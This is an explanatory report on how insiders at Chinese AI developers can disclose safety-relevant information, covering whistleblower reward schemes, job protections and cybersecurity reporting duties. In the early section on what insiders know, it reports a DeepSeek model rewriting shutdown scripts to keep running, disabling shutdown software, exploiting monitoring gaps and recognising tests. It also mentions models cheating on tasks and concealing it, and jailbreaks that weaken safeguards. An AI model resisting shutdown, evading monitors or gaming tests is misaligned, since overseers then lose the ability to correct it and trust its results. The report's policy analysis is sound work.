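# How safety-relevant information escapes or stays inside Chinese AI companies

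## What is safety-relevant information, and how can it leave an AI company?

Safety-relevant information is any fact about an AI model, its tests, its incidents or its safeguards that bears on whether the model could cause serious harm. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) produce most of this information, and insiders have it first. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or supplier with first-hand knowledge of a company's work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company.

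Much of the writing on AI whistleblowers focuses on American companies and American law, but several Chinese developers now work close to the frontier. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in overall intelligence in Artificial Analysis's tests when it was released in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). An engineer in Beijing or Hangzhou could well be the first person to notice a particular danger, and would be subject to Chinese rules on secrecy, AI and employment.

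### What insiders know that outsiders do not

Outsiders can find out a fair amount on their own, because Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, files that anyone can download, run and test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined dangerous behaviour more directly. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, which designed and ran the tests. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of the relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted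 them to its defences.

The shutdown figure calls for some caution because Concordia also found that the model often recognised this kind of benchmark as a test. All the testing was also black-box, meaning the testers sent prompts to a finished model and read its responses. They could not learn from this what happened during training or what managers knew when they approved the release.

The results of dangerous-capability tests are the clearest example of safety information that outsiders may lack. Concordia AI found that the released DeepSeek model may lower the knowledge barrier for some biological tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A company's own testers could know this months earlier, or know it about a version without safety training that the company never releases. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation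 amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks and kept the results to itself.

An altered assessment is even harder to spot from outside. If an evaluation team rates a model "high risk" for cyberattacks, a manager changes the rating to "medium", and the company publishes or files only the second version, that document may look normal. Even honest results can be published without important details. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises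 most of the results it reports. Staff at the developers presumably know more about which model did what.

Safety-relevant information also includes evidence that a model acted against instructions during training, for example by switching off a monitor or by cheating on a task and concealing it. This evidence sits in training logs that only a few people read. Outside testers sometimes catch related behaviour later. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on such internal deployment, argues that the threats can spread into society while outsiders lack the information to prepare for them.

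A skipped safeguard may leave no technical trace. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. Under that policy, a model needs one approval for the company's hosted service and another for open-weight release. If managers at a company with such a policy released the weights without the second approval, the files would be the same as in an approved release, so only someone who knew the approval process could tell that the approval was missing.

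Some evidence from other industries suggests that insiders matter this much. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite a finding that whistleblower protections bring 40 percent of fraud to light, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample worked for the organisation at fault. The sample consists of famous cases in which somebody spoke up, and 73 percent of them come from the United States. Although it provides decent evidence about who has the relevant knowledge, it is a poor guide to how often a Chinese engineer would disclose it.

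### Six routes out

A fact of this kind can travel by six routes. They differ in who sends it and, more importantly, in who ends up knowing.

| Route | Who passes the fact on | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | An employee, to a manager, a compliance office or a company reporting line | People inside the company |
| Company report to the state | The company, for example in an incident report, the notice of a security or safety event that it must send to the authorities | Officials at the receiving authority, and other agencies if they share it |
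| Employee report to the state | An employee, through a hotline, website or letter | Officials, and often the company once they start asking questions |
| Company publication | The company, in a technical report, a risk policy or an outside test that it releases | Everyone, including rivals and foreign governments |
| Public disclosure at home | An insider, through a social media post or a Chinese journalist | The Chinese public, for as long as the item stays up, and anyone abroad who is watching |
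| Disclosure abroad | An insider, to a foreign journalist, researcher or official | The recipient, and then whoever the recipient tells |

An employee can report to the state anonymously or make a real-name report, in which they identify themselves to the authority. Either way, the company may work out who made the report, because details about one training run point to the handful of people who worked on it.

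People often use several routes in turn. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside it, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outside party. Those who turned to an outsider later had usually reported internally without result. A company can also pass a concern on itself, by turning an engineer's internal report into an incident report to a regulator or a paragraph in a published technical report. This is probably the least burdensome way for a fact to get out, but it depends entirely on management.

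A company's publications can include unwelcome facts. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings on shutdown scripts, and it had agreed to Concordia's fee in advance. But a developer that commissions a test still decides which model to hand over and when. Disclosures by insiders are the only ones that management does not select.

Spreading safety-relevant information more widely can also do harm. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that public details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it, and that a rule protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain a rival's trade secrets by hiring its staff. Ganz and Koch want strong protection for internal reports and for confidential reports to authorities. They do not recommend that American law give public disclosure the same protection, although international best practice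 protects it when the public faces urgent or grave danger. A confidential report to a competent regulator may be enough to get a dangerous model fixed, but it gives no information to a foreign government trying to check whether China is keeping an agreement.

### The companies and the authorities

These insiders work for, or supply, a fairly small group of developers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, which passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, currently makes the V4 family of models. Its earlier R1 reasoning model shocked investors and set off a record one-day loss for the chip maker Nvidia, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models and released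 GLM-5.3 in stages, which the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) covered in September.

MiniMax builds multimodal models, which handle images, video and sound as well as text, and launched its H3 model in July 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, makes the Pangu models. It also makes the Ascend chips that other developers run their models on, so some of its staff are insiders as suppliers to those developers. Other lists differ. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) names seven leading developers, including the search company Baidu but not ByteDance or Huawei.

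Four state bodies matter most as recipients of safety-relevant information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and receives reports of software vulnerabilities. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces product, competition and consumer rules, so it gets involved when a company sells an unsafe product or advertises falsely. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. An insider is more likely to worry about an MSS leak investigation than to consider taking a safety concern to the ministry.

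### A breach of law and a danger that breaks no law

Whether a company has broken a rule heavily affects what an authority can do with a report, and it can also determine whether the law protects the employee who made it. In an example from LawAI, a company's internal tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute protects that employee only if the release violated a law or regulation, however catastrophic the risk. American trade secret law has a similar gap, because its immunity for confidential disclosures to officials covers only suspected violations of law.

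Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger as such. Illinois protects employees who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, but only if the harm happens in certain listed ways. Ganz and Koch would drop the list because nobody can name in advance every way a new technology might kill people.

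The narrower rule, which covers only breaches, is easier to apply. An official can check a reported breach against the written rules, and a company can know beforehand which disclosures its staff may lawfully make. Assessing a risk takes technical judgement, and competent engineers disagree, so the receiving agency needs its own experts to tell real warnings from mistaken ones. But the rules for AI lag behind the technology, so a system that accepts only reports of breaches will miss many of the most important facts.

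The examples from earlier fall on different sides of this line. Altering an assessment is a breach if the law required the company to make the assessment and submit it truthfully, but may only be bad practice if the assessment was purely internal. Releasing weights without an approval that only the company's own policy demands breaks a safety commitment, which is a voluntary public promise about how the company tests, secures or discloses the risks of its models, but it does not necessarily break a law. A dangerous test result, or a model that disobeyed its developers in training, normally violates nothing by itself. Any of these answers can change when a regulator turns a recommended practice into a duty, so an insider in China has to know which official documents create duties and which only give advice.

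### The ranks of Chinese rules

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes layers of general statutes, targeted administrative measures and technical standards, which regulators add to piece by piece. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the binding layers.

Statutes rank second only to the constitution in Chinese law. The National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee pass them, and only a statute can create a crime or set its punishment. Chambers, a legal directory, counts three statutes as the core of AI governance: the Cybersecurity Law (2017), whose latest amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, the Data Security Law (2021), and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). Regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next and mostly fill in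 the detail of statutes. One example is the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since 1 January 2025.

Ministry measures rank below statutes and State Council regulations. The CAC, MIIT and other central bodies issue them, often jointly. Much of the law specific to AI takes this form, including the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which came into force on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Ministry measures bind companies, but they may not add duties or reduce rights without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Measures from different ministries carry equal weight, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. The CAC therefore could not issue a measure exempting an employee from a statute on state secrets, even if it wanted the employee's information.

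Voluntary standards and guidelines come next, and do not bind by themselves. Many of those on AI come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC, having made its rules on generative AI, has kept its influence through this committee's frameworks and been in no hurry to issue more binding law. TC260 also writes practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster classes as practical guidance and not as regulation. One of them, from September 2025, sets out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, and AI Safety in China noted that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. (Some national standards are mandatory. A code beginning "GB/T" marks a recommended one, and plain "GB" a mandatory one.)

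Expert drafts have no legal force, so an employee cannot rely on one in court. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at the China University of Political Science and Law have each written a model AI law, and a group at Nanjing University added a third, much shorter text in April 2026, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported. These texts are easy to mistake for government bills, especially in translation. One of them gained provisions to protect whistleblowers in 2025, according to AI Safety in China. The government does intend to speed up AI legislation, as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) noted in July.

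## Does Chinese law protect employees who report wrongdoing or danger?

Chinese law protects some employees who report wrongdoing, and authorities sometimes pay them. Both the protection and the payment depend on the employee's industry, which authority they report to, and often whether that authority punishes anyone. China has no unified whistleblower law, according to *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026), a guide from the international law firm CMS. Employees have to rely on separate rules that different ministries wrote for different problems, and none of the main ones deals specifically with AI.

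### The patchwork

The 2008 Basic Rules for Enterprise Internal Control require listed companies to set up an internal hotline, establish procedures for handling reports and protect the people who make them. *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, an overview by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, notes that the Basic Rules are mandatory only for listed companies and give little guidance on what this protection consists of. State-owned enterprises under the central government have had a similar duty since 2022, and financial institutions have their own rules. A privately held AI start-up would probably fall outside all of these rules.

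In 2016 the national prosecutors' office, the police ministry and the finance ministry issued provisions on reporting "duty crimes", the crimes that officials commit in office. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026) reports that under these and related rules, the authorities must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential throughout and protect their close relatives where necessary. People who retaliate risk penalties up to imprisonment. These protections are fairly strong, but they would help an AI engineer only in an unusual case, such as reporting a regulator who took a bribe to approve a model.

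In 2019 the State Council widened the policy through guiding opinions on business regulation. It told departments to set up whistleblower systems, including inside companies, and encouraged them to reward and protect people who report serious violations. Guiding opinions are meant to guide government departments, so a dismissed engineer could make little use of them against an employer.

Regulators created the reward schemes mostly sector by sector. SAMR and the finance ministry issued the first nationwide cross-industry scheme in 2021 and added a notice for insiders at food companies in 2024. A notice for insiders in drugs and medical devices followed in May 2025. In December 2025 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which supervises the stock and futures markets, replaced its reporting rules with provisions that use the word "whistleblower" in their title. The old rules had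 offered rewards since 2014.

### What the reward schemes cover

| | Market regulation | Drugs and medical devices | Securities and futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 December 2021 | 29 May 2025 | 30 December 2025 |
| Who may report | Any natural person | Insiders only, including people who left within the past year | Insiders and the wider public |
| On what | Major violations that market regulators handle, in four categories | Major violations of drug and device safety rules | Major violations that seriously harm market order, financial security or investors |
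| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | Yes, but the person must give a real name to claim the money |
| Main conditions for payment | Key evidence, facts new to the regulator, and a closed case that ended in a penalty or criminal prosecution | The same | At least 1 million yuan in fines and confiscations, with enough collected to cover the reward |
| Reward | Normally 1, 3 or 5 percent of the penalty, up to 1 million yuan | The same rates and cap, with room for a higher award in grave cases | 3 percent, up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 1 million for insiders and exceptional cases |
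| Ban on dismissing the whistleblower | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2021 measures, available in full as 誓节镇's *市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励暂行办法* (2022), define a major violation largely as one that is a suspected crime or leads to an order to stop business or close down, the loss of a licence, or a "relatively large" fine or confiscation. Provinces decide what counts as large. Shanghai's current rules, 上海市市场监督管理局's *上海市市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励实施办法* (2025), set the threshold for companies at 100,000 yuan.

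The violation must also fit one of four categories. The first covers the safety of food, drugs, industrial products and "special equipment" such as boilers and lifts. The others are violations that pose regional or systemic risk, violations with a large social impact that seriously endanger people or property, and violations that lead to criminal prosecution.

The 2021 scheme handles anonymity fairly well. An anonymous whistleblower gives the regulator an identifying code and agrees on a password and a way to receive updates on the case. Officials who leak a whistleblower's identity or warn the company face discipline or prosecution. But whistleblowers normally have to show identification to collect the reward, although provinces may write special procedures for anonymous claims.

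The highest rate, 5 percent, is for reports that give detailed facts and direct evidence of an especially serious violation or a suspected crime. If a case ends in some other penalty but no fine, the person who reported it can still receive at least 1,000 to 5,000 yuan. If two people separately report the same lead, only the first gets paid. Insiders can receive more than the standard rates if the local finance department agrees, and Shanghai doubles the rate for them. DLA Piper's *China's whistleblowing regulations in the spotlight* (2022) points out that insiders can collect a reward even if they took part in the violation, though other participants cannot.

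The drug and device notice, 国家药监局's *关于对药品医疗器械质量安全内部举报人举报实施奖励的公告* (2025), sets the same conditions but applies them to a different group of people. It covers current employees, temporary staff, people who left within the past year, and business contacts whose dealings with the company concern product safety. All must give their real names. The regulator may raise the reward if the violation caused deaths or serious injuries, or if the report averted a major danger. Anyone who organised the violation or was its main perpetrator is ineligible for a reward.

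For securities, the rules in force keep the figures from the September 2025 draft. *吹哨人”奖励工作规定发布实施* by 昝 (2026), a newspaper summary of the final provisions, gives the same 1 million yuan threshold, 3 percent rate and two caps as the CSRC's own account of the draft, 中国证监会's *《证券期货违法行为吹哨人奖励工作规定（征求意见稿）》修订说明* (2025). The draft allowed investigators to ask an insider for help as their work required, but the final provisions require them to get the insider's agreement first.

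A whistleblower would earn 30,000 yuan from the smallest securities case that qualifies. An insider reaches the cap of 1 million yuan when the penalty is about 33 million. Penalties of this size are not rare in Chinese securities enforcement. *证监会：依法从严打击违法违规行为* (昝, 2026) reported that the CSRC made 661 penalty decisions in 2025 and imposed 15.47 billion yuan in fines and confiscations. The average was about 23 million yuan per decision, which would bring a reward of roughly 700,000 yuan at 3 percent, though a few very large fines probably pull the average up.

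### Whistleblowers in 17 cases

The CSRC has started to use its new scheme, announcing on 18 September 2026 that it would reward the whistleblowers behind 17 cases (刘 and 刘, 2026, *中国证监会拟对17起案件线索的“吹哨人”给予奖励*). *证监会公示首批“吹哨人”奖励名单！最高奖励100万元* (吴, 2026) calls them the first batch in its headline. The whistleblowers must register by 18 December 2026 or lose the reward. They receive no individual notice, so they have to spot the announcement themselves (财新网, 2026, *证监会拟奖励17宗案件“吹哨人” 奖金最高100万元*). Anonymous whistleblowers must now supply their real names and proof that the tip was theirs. An insider who cannot prove insider status gets the ordinary reward.

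*证监会拟对17起案件线索的“吹哨人”给予奖励* (范, 2026) lists all 17 cases, which give a decent idea of what the scheme is good at. Nine are about companies that broke disclosure rules. Others involve insider trading, private funds and unlicensed securities business. In one case, an accounting firm forged, altered and destroyed working papers from its audit of a listed company. The regulator punished the firm for tampering with a professional record, and a tip contributed to the case. This is fairly close to the kind of case that could come up at an AI company.

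The penalty decisions on the list date from 2021 to 2025, so at least one whistleblower has waited around five years since the penalty, and longer since the tip. The CSRC published the offenders' names but not the whistleblowers', and readers therefore cannot tell from the list how many whistleblowers were insiders or whether they kept their jobs.

### What protects the job

Two labour rules apply across industries. Article 101 of the Labor Law provides for a fine on an employer that retaliates against an employee who reports it. Under Article 30 of the Regulations on Labor Security Supervision, the labour authority first orders the company to remedy the retaliation, and fines it 2,000 to 20,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $3,000) only if it ignores the order. A company could therefore dismiss an engineer who reported it and avoid a fine under Article 30 by reversing the dismissal only if the authority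 orders it to.

Even the maximum is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, so the protection depends largely on how often labour authorities issue such orders and how closely they follow them up. CMS gives no figures on either. Both provisions concern the work of labour inspectors, so they most clearly protect a worker who reports something like unpaid wages. CMS does not say they are limited to such reports, but a company's lawyers might well argue that they don't cover a report to the CAC about an AI model.

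The two newest sector schemes protect employees better. The drug and device notice forbids companies to retaliate by ending or changing an employment contract, and regulators must punish more heavily if the retaliation amounts to evading an inspection or destroying evidence. The securities provisions contain a similar ban. They also let the CSRC treat retaliation as a defect in the company's governance and internal controls, with heavier consequences if compliance or audit staff took part. A listed company probably worries about this more than about 20,000 yuan, because it involves the regulator the company depends on. The 2021 measures promise confidentiality but have no clause on dismissal.

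### An engineer finds an altered test

In the earlier case of the altered assessment, an engineer at a Chinese developer rates a model "high risk" for cyberattacks shortly before its release, and a manager changes the rating to "medium". The company files the altered assessment, although the law requires a truthful one. The engineer has the original results and wants to report this. Suppose the authorities would eventually confirm the report and fine the company 2 million yuan.

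The 2021 measures apply across industries, but they reward only reports on matters that market regulators handle. If the company filed the false assessment with the CAC, the case would presumably belong to the CAC, and SAMR would pay no reward. The engineer would have a better chance of a reward if the company also used the false rating to advertise the model, because SAMR handles advertising violations.

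Even then, the violation has to fit one of the four categories. A language model may not count as an "industrial product", so the engineer would have to argue that the release created a systemic risk or seriously endangered the public, or hope for a criminal case.

If the market regulator accepted all that, and based its 2 million yuan fine on the violation that the engineer reported, the engineer could receive up to 100,000 yuan at the top rate of 5 percent. In Shanghai, the doubled rate for insiders would raise the maximum to 200,000 yuan. The regulator would have to keep the engineer's identity confidential, but that may offer little protection when only five people have seen the original results. If the company worked out who had reported it and dismissed the engineer, only the general labour rules would protect the engineer.

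The drug and device notice covers the engineer only if the model is part of a medical device, such as a system that reads scans, and the alteration broke device safety rules. It does not apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Where the notice applies, the reward is calculated the same way and may be higher if the report averted serious harm. The engineer must give a real name, but the notice explicitly bans dismissal.

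The securities provisions depend on what the company told investors. If a developer listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen falsely stated in its annual report that its model had passed its safety tests, an engineer reported this, and the CSRC fined the company 2 million yuan for misleading investors, the reward would be 60,000 yuan. The engineer could make the first report anonymously and would also be protected by the ban on dismissal. The CSRC has less reason to act if no investor in the mainland markets relied on the false statement. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, list their shares in Hong Kong or New York. The scheme is even less relevant to a start-up that has never sold shares to the public.

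The older rules add little. The 2016 provisions apply only if an official was complicit, and the Basic Rules guarantee an internal hotline only at listed companies. The Cybersecurity Law gives the engineer a general right to report, but that right is separate from these reward rules and their bans on dismissal.

The engineer's own role also affects eligibility for a reward. If the manager ordered the engineer to type in the new rating, the 2021 measures would still allow a reward, since they make an exception for insiders who took part. The drug and device notice would allow one as long as the engineer was not the organiser or main perpetrator, and the securities provisions accept people with a secondary or supporting role. However, the 2021 measures exclude anyone with a legal duty to supervise or report. If the law made the company's head of safety personally responsible for reporting such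 things, that person could not collect a reward for doing so.

So when the company clearly broke the law, the engineer's legal protection ranges from decent to almost none. It depends mostly on whether the company is listed, whether the product is medical, and which authority received the altered file, and very little on how dangerous the model is.

### The same engineer, but nothing illegal happened

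Now suppose no rule required the company to run the test or show anyone the results. The manager changed the rating in an internal document, and the company made no public statement about it and released the model with the same dangerous capability. The public faces the same risk as before.

The engineer would now receive no reward under the 2021 measures, which require a penalty or a prosecution, because there can be neither without a violation. The measures set minimum payments for cases without a fine, but those cases still require some other penalty. The securities provisions do not help the engineer either, for the same reason.

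The drug and device notice comes slightly closer to covering reports of danger. It requires regulators to respond quickly when they find a safety hazard, and it encourages companies to reward staff who report risks internally. But regulators still pay a reward only when a violation is punished, and the notice's first article says it applies only to real-name reports of major violations for which the regulator pays a reward. Read strictly, the ban on dismissal might therefore protect only whistleblowers whose cases succeed, and an engineer can't know in advance whether theirs will. A regulator or court might read the ban more broadly, which would make sense because retaliation usually comes long before an investigation ends.

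Two other policies do address danger. In 2024 the State Council's work safety committee told officials to get companies to reward employees who report accident hazards internally. As 刘 (2024) reported, mines, chemical plants, transport firms and other high-risk industries were to have such systems by June 2025, and all other sectors by the end of that year. In Liaoning province, 7,529 companies had already introduced them. *食品安全内部知情人举报系统上线,谁能举报?* (赵) describes similar opinions that a cabinet-level food safety committee issued for food companies in June 2025. Employees can report lax checks on incoming goods or inadequate equipment, and the aim is to remove the risk before anything goes wrong.

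The work safety policy in principle applies to AI developers, as it does to other companies. But it covers accidents in the course of business, such as fires and explosions, and only a very generous reading would include a model that helps strangers attack a power grid. Reports also go to the company, which in this example already knows about the danger because one of its managers concealed it.

Company law may give the engineer some leverage. Article 180 of the Company Law requires directors and senior managers to act with reasonable care for the company's benefit, and CMS warns that a manager who ignores a whistleblower's allegations could breach this duty and owe the company compensation for its losses. The duty applies even if the reported problem is not illegal. This gives senior managers a legal reason to respond to an email that predicts serious harm, but it does not protect the engineer's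 job.

Only the general labour rules protect the engineer's job, and they too are weaker here, because the company can argue that the engineer was disagreeing with a business decision, not reporting wrongdoing. The engineer also has to be careful about accuracy. All three reward schemes are built around facts that an authority can verify, and a claim that a model is too dangerous to release is much easier to dispute than a claim that a number was 8 and is now 5. The drug and device notice also makes whistleblowers responsible for the truth of what they report. Under the 2021 measures, liability for false accusation requires deliberate fabrication, so it does not cover an honest mistake about a model's abilities.

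### Could China extend these schemes to AI?

There is a good case that China could extend its whistleblower rewards to AI companies without much difficulty. Regulators have already followed the 2021 measures with notices for insiders at food companies and at drug and device makers. The CSRC developed its own reward scheme separately and earlier, so more than one regulator knows how to run one, and such schemes are still spreading. *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing's market regulator published draft rules in July 2026 offering up to 1 million yuan per case for tips on online food delivery and e-commerce. The regulator's explanation of the draft, *关于《北京市市场监管领域违法行为举报有功人员奖励暂行办法》的修订说明* (北京市市场监督管理局), includes a separate chapter on insiders. The draft rules do not target AI models, but they would bring the scheme to technology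 companies in Beijing, where Moonshot AI is based.

Chinese officials' reasons for wanting insiders to report food safety problems apply at least as well to AI. Liu Jun, a deputy head of SAMR, argued in July 2025 that people who work with ingredients and equipment every day are the most sensitive to anything abnormal, and that their reports can make up for gaps in supervision. An inspector can take a sample of milk powder to a laboratory, but nobody can do the same with a training run that ended months ago or a test result that a manager deleted.

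Zhong Lun says the drug regulators may have limited their scheme to insiders because enforcement requires technical expertise and first-hand data. The notice's definition of an insider would fit AI companies quite well, since it would include someone who left the evaluation team six months ago and perhaps a contractor who helped test the model.

The CAC and the finance ministry could probably do this with a joint notice, as the drug regulator did, without waiting for a general AI law. The notice could cover false assessments, unreported incidents and missing safeguards wherever the law already forbids them, and copy the 2025 schemes' ban on dismissal. The engineer in the first version of the example would then have one obvious authority to report to and the same protection at every company.

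In the second version the engineer would still have nothing. The existing schemes seem a poor fit mainly because they require a proven and punished violation. That requirement works well for fraud, where the violation and the harm are more or less the same thing and the size of the fine partly reflects how serious it was. With frontier AI, the violation and the harm can be unrelated. A company may be fined for filing a form late but not for lawfully releasing a model with a dangerous capability. A reward set as a percentage of the fine can therefore bear little relation to the danger reported. If an authority fined a company 100,000 yuan for a false filing about a catastrophic risk, even the top rate of 5 percent would give the whistleblower 5,000 yuan, which is little compared with an AI engineer's career.

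Rewards are also slow, because investigators must close a case before anyone gets paid, and the CSRC's list shows that this can take years. The delay is acceptable for accounting fraud, where the regulator can still fine the company afterwards. But nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has released them, so a report is far more useful before the release than after it. The percentage schemes do not pay extra for early reports, except that the drug regulator may raise an award when a report prevents harm.

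The case for the requirement is fair when applied to rewards but much less convincing for job protection. A defender could argue that it keeps out weak and malicious reports, and that CAC officials cannot be expected to settle every technical dispute inside a company. But a legislator can protect jobs separately from paying rewards. The Illinois rule protects good-faith reports of danger without waiting for a penalty.

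Existing Chinese rules already contain most of what a similar scheme would need. The work safety and food policies reward people for reporting a hazard before any violation has occurred, and the drug and securities rules forbid companies to dismiss insiders who report to the state. No current scheme offers both the rewards and the protection for AI. A notice that did so would have to name an authority with enough technical staff to judge the reports, and protect engineers from the day they report, whatever the authority concludes.

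## What must or may be reported under China's AI and cybersecurity rules?

The reward schemes leave most AI engineers without an obvious authority to report to. The Cybersecurity Law helps a little, since its right to report applies in every industry and does not depend on a fine or a conviction. But most of the duties in China's AI and cybersecurity rules fall on companies, so the state normally learns of a danger only if management reports it.

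### Acts that endanger cybersecurity

Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law lets any individual or organisation report acts that endanger cybersecurity to the CAC's offices, the telecoms regulators, the police or another relevant department. The department must handle the report promptly or, if the matter belongs elsewhere, pass it to the right one. It must also keep the whistleblower's details secret and protect their lawful rights and interests. This summary follows the text in force since 1 January 2026, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The right predates the latest amendments, which changed the article's number from 14 to 15 but not its wording, according to the full list in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

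An engineer who isn't sure whether the CAC or MIIT handles a problem can therefore report it to either. Unlike the reward schemes, Article 15 does not require a real name or key evidence.

The law offers much weaker protection at work. Under its penalty chapter, officials can be disciplined for neglecting their duties or misusing the information they receive, but there is no penalty for a company that dismisses a whistleblower. The engineer could argue that keeping a job is one of the "lawful rights and interests" that the department must protect. However, the law gives the department no specific power to reverse a dismissal, so the engineer would probably have to rely on the general labour rules and their fines of up to 20,000 yuan.

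Whether a dangerous model counts as an act endangering cybersecurity depends on what kind of danger it poses. Article 76 defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running stably by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents, and to keep network data intact, secret and available. Article 29's examples of acts that endanger it include breaking into other people's networks, disrupting them, stealing data, and supplying programs and tools specifically used for those purposes.

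Some AI dangers fit this easily. If intruders copy a developer's model weights, they have stolen network data. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escapes a test environment and enters another company's system, an employee can report an intrusion. The employer may reply, however, that nobody intended one.

A model that is merely good at hacking is a less clear case. It resembles a tool for intrusion, but Article 29 covers tools *specifically* used for that, and a general-purpose model has many other uses, such as translating contracts. A model that gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus endangers people but not networks, so on a plain reading Article 15 doesn't cover it.

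The rules can also be read more broadly. Article 24 requires providers of network products and services to fix "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" immediately, and to inform users and the authorities as regulations require. A hosted chatbot is a network service, and a safeguard that anyone can get around with a jailbreak is arguably a defect in it. An engineer worried about the virus advice might therefore do better to report it as a failed safeguard in an online service than as a biological danger. An official could accept this argument, but the engineer can't be sure of that beforehand.

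Article 20 of the amended law covers AI. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed compliance duties but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. An employee cannot do much with the article today, but it could matter quite a lot, because a ministry needs a statutory basis before it can add duties. The CAC could cite Article 20 if it wanted to make developers report dangerous test results.

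### Complaint channels for users and for staff

The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require providers to offer the public a convenient way to complain, publish their procedures and deadlines for handling complaints, and reply with the outcome. The measures also allow users to report a service to the authorities if they find that it breaks the law or the measures.

Both provisions address people who use a chatbot. An engineer can report, as a user, answers from the public version of the company's model, but this covers only what any other user could have found, not training logs or unpublished test results. The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

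Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law similarly requires network operators to set up channels for complaints about "network information security", but it belongs to a chapter on personal data and prohibited content.

The ethics rules that MIIT and nine other agencies issued on 3 April 2026 come closer to giving employees a reporting channel. They took effect immediately, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them in full. Article 31 requires both the authorities and the organisations that do AI work to set up "smooth channels" for reporting violations of AI ethics, and to handle the reports. Because the article does not limit reporting to users, a developer's own staff should be able to use the company's channel or an official one.

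Ethics review under these rules covers a fair amount of safety. Every organisation that does AI work must either have an ethics committee or use an outside review centre. The reviewers must check whether a system stays robust in extreme situations, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. After approval, the project's leader must promptly tell the reviewers if the ethical risks change, and the reviewers can suspend or stop the work. They normally review each project again within 12 months, or within six if it involves a listed sensitive activity, such as highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at stake.

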